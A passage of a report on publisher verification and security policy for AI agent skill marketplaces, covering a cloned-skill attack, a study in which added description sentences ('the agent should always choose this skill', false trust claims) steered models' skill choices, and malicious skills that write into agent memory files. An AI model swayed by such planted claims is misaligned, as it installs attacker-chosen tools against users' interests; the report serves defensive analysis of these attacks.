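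Each new version also goes through a security scan. By default, an Anthropic employee then publishes it, but Anthropic can allow later versions of a plugin to be published automatically if they pass. Automatic publishing is convenient for publishers who release often, but someone who steals access to the repository could release an update that no person has reviewed if it passes the scan.

The check on push access stops a stranger from submitting Example Tools' repository, but the stranger can still copy it and submit the copy. The check also can't distinguish the company from a contractor who has permission to edit the code. Anthropic accepts only one submission for each folder of a repository, so if the contractor's organisation submitted a folder first, the company would have to email Anthropic to sort it out.

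OpenAI asked for more evidence of identity when it opened its ChatGPT app directory to outside developers in December 2025. Developers had to verify their own identity or their connection to the business they were publishing for. Apps and skills are different products, but the same requirement could apply to skills.

### Names that contain a domain

A marketplace can also include evidence of the publisher's identity in a listing's name, so that users don't have to look for a badge. The MCP Registry does this for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to outside tools and data. Each server's name starts with a domain or GitHub account that the publisher has proved it controls, written as a reversed domain name. Only someone who controls example.com can use the name com.example/converter, and only someone who can publish for the GitHub account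 "example" can use io.github.example/converter.

To prove control of a domain through DNS, the publisher and the registry take these steps:

1. The publisher makes a key pair and adds the public key to the domain's DNS records.
2. To log in, the publisher's program signs the current time with the private key.
3. The registry finds the public key in the DNS records and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the registry issues a temporary credential for names that belong to that domain.

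For a GitHub name, the publisher logs in to GitHub, or a workflow presents the signed token that GitHub gives it.

The registry stores only a description of each server, and the software is usually on npm, PyPI or a similar service. So the registry also checks that the package refers back to the description. An npm package, for example, must contain the matching MCP Registry name. Without this check, a stranger could list Example Tools' package under the stranger's own name and later point the listing to something else.

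Names of this kind share the weakness of other domain checks, since whoever bought example.com after it lapsed could publish as com.example.

### Agentic Resource Discovery

In June 2026, Google announced Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a proposed standard that would let agents find skills, tools and other agents without relying on one central marketplace. The August version, *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026), is still labelled a proposal. Under ARD, Example Tools would publish a catalogue file on its own website. Search services called registries would index many such catalogues, and an agent that needed a document converter would query a registry.

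The agent might get a catalogue entry from a registry it has no reason to trust, so the entry can include a trust manifest, an optional record with cryptographic proof of the publisher's identity that traces back to the publisher's domain. According to Google, ARD passes this information to the agent, which then connects to the tool directly.

Either the registry or the agent program has to check the manifest. Google says its Agent Registry, a product for companies, can do so. If neither checks, a forged manifest will be accepted just like a real one, much as a forged PGP signature would have been by pip, which never checked them. Because the manifest is optional, an agent program also needs a rule for publishers who don't provide one. If it treats them the same as publishers who do, an impostor can avoid the check by leaving the manifest out.

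The Paperclip attacker makes a good test of all these systems, having owned both the domain getpaperclipp.com and the GitHub organisation getpaperclipai:

| Service | Check on the publisher | Would the attacker pass? | Name that users would see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| skills.sh | None beyond the GitHub account | Yes, and did | getpaperclipai |
| ClawHub | GitHub login and an unused handle | Yes | @getpaperclipai, or even @paperclipai if nobody had taken it |
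| Anthropic's directory | Push access to the repository | Yes, but a scan and usually a reviewer would follow | The plugin's own name |
| MCP Registry | Control of a domain or GitHub account | Yes | com.getpaperclipp or io.github.getpaperclipai |
| ARD | Control of a domain | Yes | getpaperclipp.com |

The attacker controlled the domain and the account, so every check would have given a correct result. On ClawHub, the attacker could also have registered Paperclip's exact GitHub name as a handle, unless somebody already had it. skills.sh and the MCP Registry would have prevented the attacker from using Paperclip's real GitHub name or domain, as would ARD if somebody checked the trust manifest. Even then, users are protected only if someone notices the difference between paperclipai and getpaperclipai.

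### When a model makes the choice

An agent can now search a marketplace and install a skill as part of a task, and the user may never see the list of candidates. In that case, a language model chooses the skill, based largely on descriptions written by the publishers.

Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested how easily a description can sway that choice. They took 100 skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories: email, travel, tax, health and prompts. For each skill they made four altered copies that did the same thing as the original. The only intended difference was one extra sentence in the description, which followed one of four strategies:

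| Strategy | What the added sentence claims |
| --- | --- |
| False advertising | The skill is the best or most advanced for this purpose |
| Assertive cue | The agent should always choose this skill over others |
| Active maintenance | The publisher updates the skill constantly |
| Trust and security | Cybersecurity teams, or all agents, trust the skill |

They also generated five realistic requests for each skill, such as a question about trends in the user's health data. In each trial, an agent received one request and chose between the original skill and an altered copy. The 100 skills, each with four altered copies and five requests, gave 2,000 trials per model. The four models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B.

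On average, the agents chose the altered copy in 77.6% of trials, compared with the roughly 50% that would be expected if the added sentences had no effect. All four models preferred the altered copies, and Gemma and Qwen chose them more than 80% of the time. False advertising and assertive cues had the largest effect, but claims about trust and maintenance also had an effect.

The true effect of the sentences may be smaller. In the paper's examples, the altered skills also have names ending in "-pro", such as travel-manager-pro, and a model might choose a "pro" version whatever its description. In one example, the altered skill is also listed first, and models sometimes favour the first option. A control group with the new name but no added sentence would have separated these influences. The sentences probably did matter, because some strategies worked better than others under the same test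 conditions.

The choice was also unusually close because the two skills were otherwise identical, which left the models little else to judge by. Skills in a real marketplace differ in what they do. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that results could change with other models or other ways of choosing, and newer models than these four are now in use.

The same study found that publishers can also influence which candidates an agent sees. When an OpenAI model ranked skills by similarity to the search term, adding about 20 tokens to SKILL.md put the altered skill among the ten best matches for its category in 80% of cases. In a simulation of ClawHub's ranking, which also counts downloads, altered skills beat the baseline in 74% of cases. So a publisher might improve a skill's position in the search results, and then its chance of being picked from them, without proving their identity.

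### Keeping the label out of the publisher's hands

In the experiment, the claim that security teams trusted a skill was false, but the model had no independent information with which to compare it. Nobody has shown from these trials that a model would believe a genuine verification record over a publisher's boast. The agent does at least need to receive such a record, and it should come from the marketplace's data rather than the skill's own text. For example, a loader could show the model two separate parts:

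```
From the marketplace
  Publisher: @example-tools
  Verified domain: example.com

From the publisher
  Description: Converts documents. Trusted by
  cybersecurity teams.
```

Separating them may not be enough, because the publisher could write "Verified domain: example.com" in the description, and a model might mistake it for the marketplace's own text. If a user wants skills only from verified publishers, it is safer for the loader to remove all the others before the model sees the list. A boastful description might still lead the model to choose one verified skill over another, but it can't get an unverified skill onto the list.

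ClawHub already handles malware in plugins this way. Its data for each plugin release includes a field showing whether the download should be blocked, and OpenClaw tells the makers of agent programs to follow that field rather than interpret the scan results themselves. ClawHub's plugin catalogue also has a field for the publisher's official badge. The documented example of a skill search result includes the publisher's handle, display name and picture, but no badge field. An agent relying on this result would have to judge the publisher partly by a display name, which anyone creating an organisation can choose.

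The marketplace also has to protect its own data. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a flaw in ClawHub that let any attacker make a skill rank first. If a similar flaw let an attacker edit the field that marks a publisher as verified, every loader that relied on the field would accept the attacker's skill. If the marketplace signed each record, loaders could detect changes made by a mirror, but not changes an attacker made before the record was signed.

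## Rules a skill marketplace could adopt

A marketplace needs rules for how thoroughly to check publishers and what to do when a skill turns out to be harmful. Several groups have proposed rules since 2024, and EU law already imposes a few.

### The recommendations so far

*Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024) describes four levels of security for package registries, from 0 (very little) to 3 (advanced). Cable and Steindler wrote it for a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it jointly with the group and calls the levels voluntary (CISA, 2024).

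Much of the document concerns logins. At level 1, a registry offers two-factor authentication. At level 2, it requires two-factor authentication for critical packages, such as the 1% with the most downloads. At level 3, everyone must use it, and maintainers of critical packages must use a login method that resists phishing. Build provenance appears only at level 3. No level requires a publisher's legal name, and a registry only has to confirm that the email address works. This focus on logins suits npm, where attackers have often taken over legitimate publishers' accounts. It would have done less against the early attacks on ClawHub, because those attackers opened their own accounts.

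The June draft of *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends that every published skill be signed, that installers reject unsigned ones, and that marketplaces verify who their publishers are. One entry, *AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise*, adds that the signature should cover SKILL.md and every other file the skill declares, and that a public log should record each publication, update and deletion.

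Version 1.0 of the list came out on 17 August 2026. According to Adversa AI's *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained*, the list has no severity scores and isn't numbered by priority. Adversa, a security company that helped review the list, would start with an inventory of installed skills, then a sandbox, then separate credentials for each skill. It makes a free tool for those steps, so it has some interest in recommending that order. But all three steps limit the damage from a malicious skill, whoever signed it.

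*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on skills, recommends signatures from authors, version pinning, audits of the other skills, tools and services that a skill relies on, and continuous monitoring for unexpected behaviour while a skill runs.

A marketplace can require signatures and audit dependencies on its own, but monitoring and pinning happen on the user's side, so they depend on the companies that make agent programs.

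Li and colleagues want a marketplace to reserve each namespace for a publisher whose identity it has verified. This would stop a stranger from publishing as @example-tools. It would not by itself prevent look-alike names, although Li and colleagues say it would, because the stranger could verify a real identity and register @example-toolz. To catch those names, the marketplace would also have to compare new names with existing ones.

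Twelve accounts reportedly published the 1,184 malicious skills that one security company counted on ClawHub, and a single account published 677 of them. An upload limit might have helped as much as an identity check. If new publishers could add only five skills a week, that account would have needed more than two and a half years to publish all 677.

| Proposal | Signing | Publisher's identity | After a skill turns out bad |
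| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cable and Steindler | Build provenance, at the highest level | A working email address | Advisories that programs can read |
| OWASP | A signature on every skill | Marketplaces verify publishers | Revocation of a key, a version or a publisher |
| Jiang and colleagues | The author's signature on every skill | No separate check among the four measures | Less freedom for the skill to act |
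| Li and colleagues | Signatures from verified publishers | A namespace tied to a verified identity | A way to revoke installed copies |

The Agentic AI Foundation seems to have published no security guidance by early December 2026. The guidance Anthropic proposed for its roadmap is for people who write and install skills, and might not cover marketplaces. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the standard, and Jones says a steering committee from several companies will guide it. The committee could add security requirements to the standard, but Li and colleagues point out that these would have an effect only if the member companies built them into their own products.

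### Three policies

These proposals mostly leave open how much to require of each publisher. A marketplace could require signatures and identity checks from everyone, require more as a skill gains access or users, or let anyone publish and leave the checking to the organisations that use the skills.

Take two publishers: Moth, a hobbyist who uses a pseudonym, and Example Tools. Suppose also that a thief later takes over Example Tools' account.

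**Checks for everyone.** Signing is easy for Moth, because a key or a pseudonymous account is enough. The identity check is harder, since Moth has to trust the marketplace with a legal name. Some hobbyists would stop publishing, and others would tell users to install from a git address, where no marketplace checks anything. Google's identity rule for Android developers has met much the same objection. Example Tools already has its registration papers and would spend an hour or two on the check. The identity check doesn't help once the thief has the account, but the signature blocks a malicious release if the thief doesn't have the key. The main benefit of universal identity checks is that a banned attacker needs a new identity to return.

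Most of that effort would go into checking publishers whose skills hardly anyone uses. If a marketplace has 100,000 publishers, and each check costs it $3 and takes the publisher half an hour, checking everyone would cost $300,000 and take 50,000 hours of publishers' time. Checking only the 2,000 publishers with the most popular skills would cost $6,000 and take 1,000 hours. On skills.sh, where 1.2% of skills account for 94% of installations, checking only the publishers of the most popular skills could cover most of what people install.

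A marketplace could require more checks as a skill gets more access. Jiang and colleagues propose four tiers of trust. In the lowest, the agent sees only a skill's name and description. In the second, it reads the instructions. In the third, it may act under supervision, and in the highest, it acts without asking each time. A skill moves up after behaving reliably, and one safety violation moves it down.

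Tiers work only if the agent program enforces them. OWASP's draft proposes a skill format with a risk rating from L0 (safe) to L3 (destructive), but the publisher sets the rating, and an attacker would choose L0. If a loader gives every skill the user's full privileges, every skill belongs in the top tier, even one that contains only text.

**Checks that rise with installations.** A marketplace can apply this rule without help from the loader. If skills.sh had checked publishers once a skill reached 1,000 installations, it would have checked the publisher of the cloned Paperclip skills at least six days before the attacker added malware to them. One of the clones was already listed with 2,264 installations on 5 July 2026, when they were still harmless. The attacker's domain was three days old, so a minimum age of six months, as on the Visual Studio Code Marketplace, would have stopped the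 clone from getting verified status, while a domain check without a minimum age would not have. The marketplace could then have held back the clone's updates.

An attacker who inflated a skill's installation count would only trigger the check sooner. A patient attacker could avoid it by publishing many skills that each stay below 1,000 installations, so the marketplace should count installations across all of a publisher's skills. The attacker could still open more accounts, and the first 1,000 users of any skill would get little protection.

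Moth could stay anonymous until a skill became popular. The marketplace could then let Moth choose between giving a legal name and having a person review every update. For Example Tools' popular skills, the marketplace could require a phishing-resistant login and a second person's approval for each release, which would make the thief's job much harder.

**Open publishing.** Moth and Example Tools don't have to do anything, and the organisations that use their skills do the checking. OWASP recommends that organisations keep an inventory of installed skills, approve each one before use, and support an internal copy of the approved ones. It cites the security company Trail of Bits, which advises using an internal marketplace because it had bypassed, in under an hour, every public scanner it tested. If the thief published a malicious update, an organisation with an internal copy would be safe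 until somebody approved it.

A person at home has no such organisation. The policy also duplicates work. If 500 companies each spend two hours reviewing the same skill, they spend 1,000 hours on a review the marketplace could have done once. However, 500 reviewers are more likely than one to notice something odd.

| Policy | Moth | Example Tools | The thief | Who bears most of the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
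| Checks for everyone | Gives a legal name or leaves | Some paperwork | Fails without the signing key | Small honest publishers |
| Rising checks | Stays anonymous until a skill is popular or needs more access | Stricter logins for popular skills | Also needs a second person's approval | The marketplace and popular publishers |
| Open publishing | No burden | No burden as a publisher | Reaches everyone who hasn't pinned a version | Users, especially those without a security team |

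For a large public marketplace, the best of the three policies seems to be rising checks, combined with signatures from every publisher because signatures are cheap and don't require a name. A company can still keep its own approved list, whichever policy the marketplace chooses.

### Responding to a bad skill

Suppose the thief publishes version 1.2 of Example Tools' convert-document skill, which steals passwords. The marketplace has several possible responses:

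- **Withdraw the version.** Nobody can install 1.2, but 1.1 stays available.
- **Remove the skill.** All its versions disappear from the marketplace, which should keep the name reserved so that nobody else can take it.
- **Suspend the publisher.** The account can't upload anything until the marketplace lifts the suspension.
- **Tell the people who installed it.** They need to know which version was bad, what it did and how to clean up.
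- **Hear an appeal.** Somebody who didn't make the original decision looks at it again.

Here the marketplace should withdraw version 1.2 and lock the account until Example Tools recovers it. If the marketplace could only ban publishers and hide all their releases, it would also remove version 1.1 and the company's other skills, none of which was harmful, and prevent the company from publishing a clean version 1.3. Some skill registries do hide all of a publisher's releases when they ban its account, so one stolen token or false alarm can remove years of legitimate releases.

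| What happened | The version | The publisher's other skills | The account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A thief published it | Withdraw | Keep, after checking for other changes | Lock until the owner recovers it |
| The publisher wrote malware on purpose | Remove the whole skill | Hide until someone has reviewed them | Suspend |
| An honest release has a security flaw | Warn users, and withdraw it once a fix exists | Keep | Leave alone |
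| A scanner is suspicious of a new release | Hold until someone has looked | Keep | Leave alone |

OWASP also recommends separate ways to revoke a signing key, a single version (identified by its digest) and a whole publisher. Revoking a key is a broad response to one bad version, because without trusted timestamps it also invalidates every skill signed with that key before the key was stolen.

As the Paperclip case showed, taking a skill off the marketplace does nothing for people who already have it. Li and colleagues point out that copies also survived in other repositories and in directories that had mirrored the listing, and that nothing in the skill format carries a revocation to a copy. A marketplace and a loader could arrange one between them, with a list of revoked skills like the one in the MOAT proposal:

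1. The marketplace adds the digest of the bad version to a signed list, with the reason.
2. Each loader regularly downloads the list and compares it with the skills on the user's computer. The marketplace doesn't have to know who installed what.
3. If a skill matches, the loader stops using it and shows the user the warning.

OWASP suggests that the loader check the list whenever it loads a skill and keep a saved copy only for a limited time. If that limit is 24 hours, a bad skill might run for up to a day after it is listed. An attacker who can block downloads of new copies of the list could keep the skill running longer, unless the loader also stops loading skills when its copy is out of date.

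When a marketplace warns users about a malicious skill, it should tell them what to do besides deleting the skill's folder. OWASP describes malicious skills that write instructions into the agent's identity or memory files, which remain after the skill is deleted. Users may need to restore those files and change any passwords the skill could have read. Marketplaces should also share warnings with each other. OWASP's draft reports that the same attackers published malicious skills on both ClawHub and skills.sh, which weren't sharing scan results.

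Publishers need a way to appeal because scanners often flag legitimate skills. Adversa found that the scanners it measured each flagged between 9% and 62% of them. A marketplace that automatically banned publishers based on these results would drive away a large share of its honest publishers. The marketplace can block a suspicious release immediately, since a short delay does little harm, but a person should decide whether to suspend the publisher. User reports need similar care, because a few accounts working together could get a competitor's skills removed.

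### The EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Article 30 requires online platforms where consumers can make contracts with traders to identify those traders before letting them use the platform. Traders must provide a name, address, phone number, email address, identity document, payment account details and any trade-register number. The platform must make its best efforts to check this information. It must also show users the trader's contact details, which can include a home address if the trader runs the business from home.

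A trader is anyone acting for purposes related to their business or profession, so the rule would cover Example Tools selling a skill to consumers, but not Moth sharing one as a hobby. An attacker can claim to be a hobbyist, so the rule does more to help people in a dispute with a business than to keep out malware.

Whether the rule covers a marketplace of free skills is unsettled, because downloading a free skill under a licence may not create the kind of contract that Article 30 requires. An index such as skills.sh may also fall outside the DSA's definition of a platform, which covers services that store information at their users' request, because publishers don't apply to be listed there. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in yearly turnover or assets are exempt from the trader rules in most cases.

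The DSA also affects how a marketplace deals with bad skills. A service that hosts skills generally has to give the publisher reasons for removing one or suspending an account, even if the service is small. Larger platforms must accept complaints about such decisions free of charge for at least six months, and can't rely on software alone to decide them. If a platform covered by the trader rules learns that a trader sold consumers something illegal, it must tell everyone who bought it in the previous six months and whose contact details it has. A skill marketplace with no user accounts would have to post a public notice instead.

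### The Cyber Resilience Act and product liability

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that contain software. The version adopted in 2024 takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The main requirements, such as secure design and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027.

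If the Act covers convert-document, the hijacked release is probably a severe incident, because it put malicious code into the product. Example Tools would then have to send the authorities a first warning within a day of learning of it.

Open-source software is outside the Act unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, so Moth's free skill would normally be exempt. The status of a company's free skill is less clear, because regulators could well treat it as commercial if, for example, Example Tools gives it away to attract customers to its paid converter. The Act also places lighter duties on "stewards", which are organisations, such as foundations, that support open-source projects intended for commercial use.

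It is also unclear whether the Act covers skills without scripts at all, because it defines software as computer code and a SKILL.md file may contain only English prose. A regulator could argue that this prose should count because an agent acts on it much as a computer acts on code, but the definition doesn't explicitly include it.

According to the Act's introductory text, merely hosting software on an open repository or package manager doesn't count as putting it on the market. A marketplace that sells skills, or supplies them as part of its own paid agent, is more likely to count as a distributor. It would then have to check that the manufacturer had met certain requirements.

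The EU's new product liability rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly cover software. Consumers can claim for damage such as the loss of personal data files. The rules exclude open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Their introductory text also excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books, so a court might have to decide whether a text-only skill is more like a program or a book.

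### US rules

No general federal rule seems to require a skill marketplace to identify its publishers. The closest is the INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, which requires online marketplaces to collect and verify the details of high-volume sellers, meaning those with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within a year. It covers only tangible goods, so it doesn't apply to skills.

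Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for what their users publish. Courts haven't settled whether it would protect a marketplace that recommended a malicious skill or whose agent installed one automatically. It probably wouldn't protect the marketplace's own statements, such as a "verified" label.

A marketplace's statements about how it checks publishers fall under the Federal Trade Commission's ban on deceptive practices. In 2014 the commission accused TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, of skipping its promised yearly reviews more than 1,000 times. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. A skill marketplace that promised regular checks on its verified publishers and didn't carry them out could face a similar case.

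### Does a verified label do more harm than good?

TRUSTe's seals are also some of the best evidence that a label can mislead. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. He attributed this partly to adverse selection, since a dishonest site has more to gain from a seal than a site people already trust, and can get one if the requirements are lax.

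Skill marketplaces could easily repeat this. An unknown publisher gains more from a "verified" label than Google does, and criminals have already paid Fox Tempest thousands of dollars to look legitimate. Li and colleagues warn that presenting scanned skills as vetted in a catalogue overstates what the scan supports. But their analysis also gives a reason for some kind of label. They say that when users can't verify who published a skill, popularity is the only sign of quality left, and attackers can fake it.

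The usual reply is that people behave better when others know who they are. This is convincing for publishers with something to lose, but much less so for a thief with stolen documents. The money-radar skill on ClawHub, for example, steered users towards the publisher's referral links. A registered financial business that did so under its own name would risk complaints, fines and the loss of its customers. Edelman's study also offers some support for the reply, because BBBOnline, a competing seal with stricter requirements, appeared to have a small positive value.

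Much of the deterrent comes from checking a publisher's identity, which a marketplace can do without displaying a prominent label. For a pseudonymous publisher such as Moth, it could show users only the pseudonym and keep the legal name private for use after serious abuse. Moth would still have to trust the marketplace to keep the name safe.

The marketplace could replace the "verified" label for companies with the facts it has checked, such as "Has controlled example.com since March 2025". Users would be less likely to mistake this for a promise that the skill is safe. It would also have made the Paperclip clone look suspicious, because the label would have shown that the publisher had controlled the domain for only a few days.
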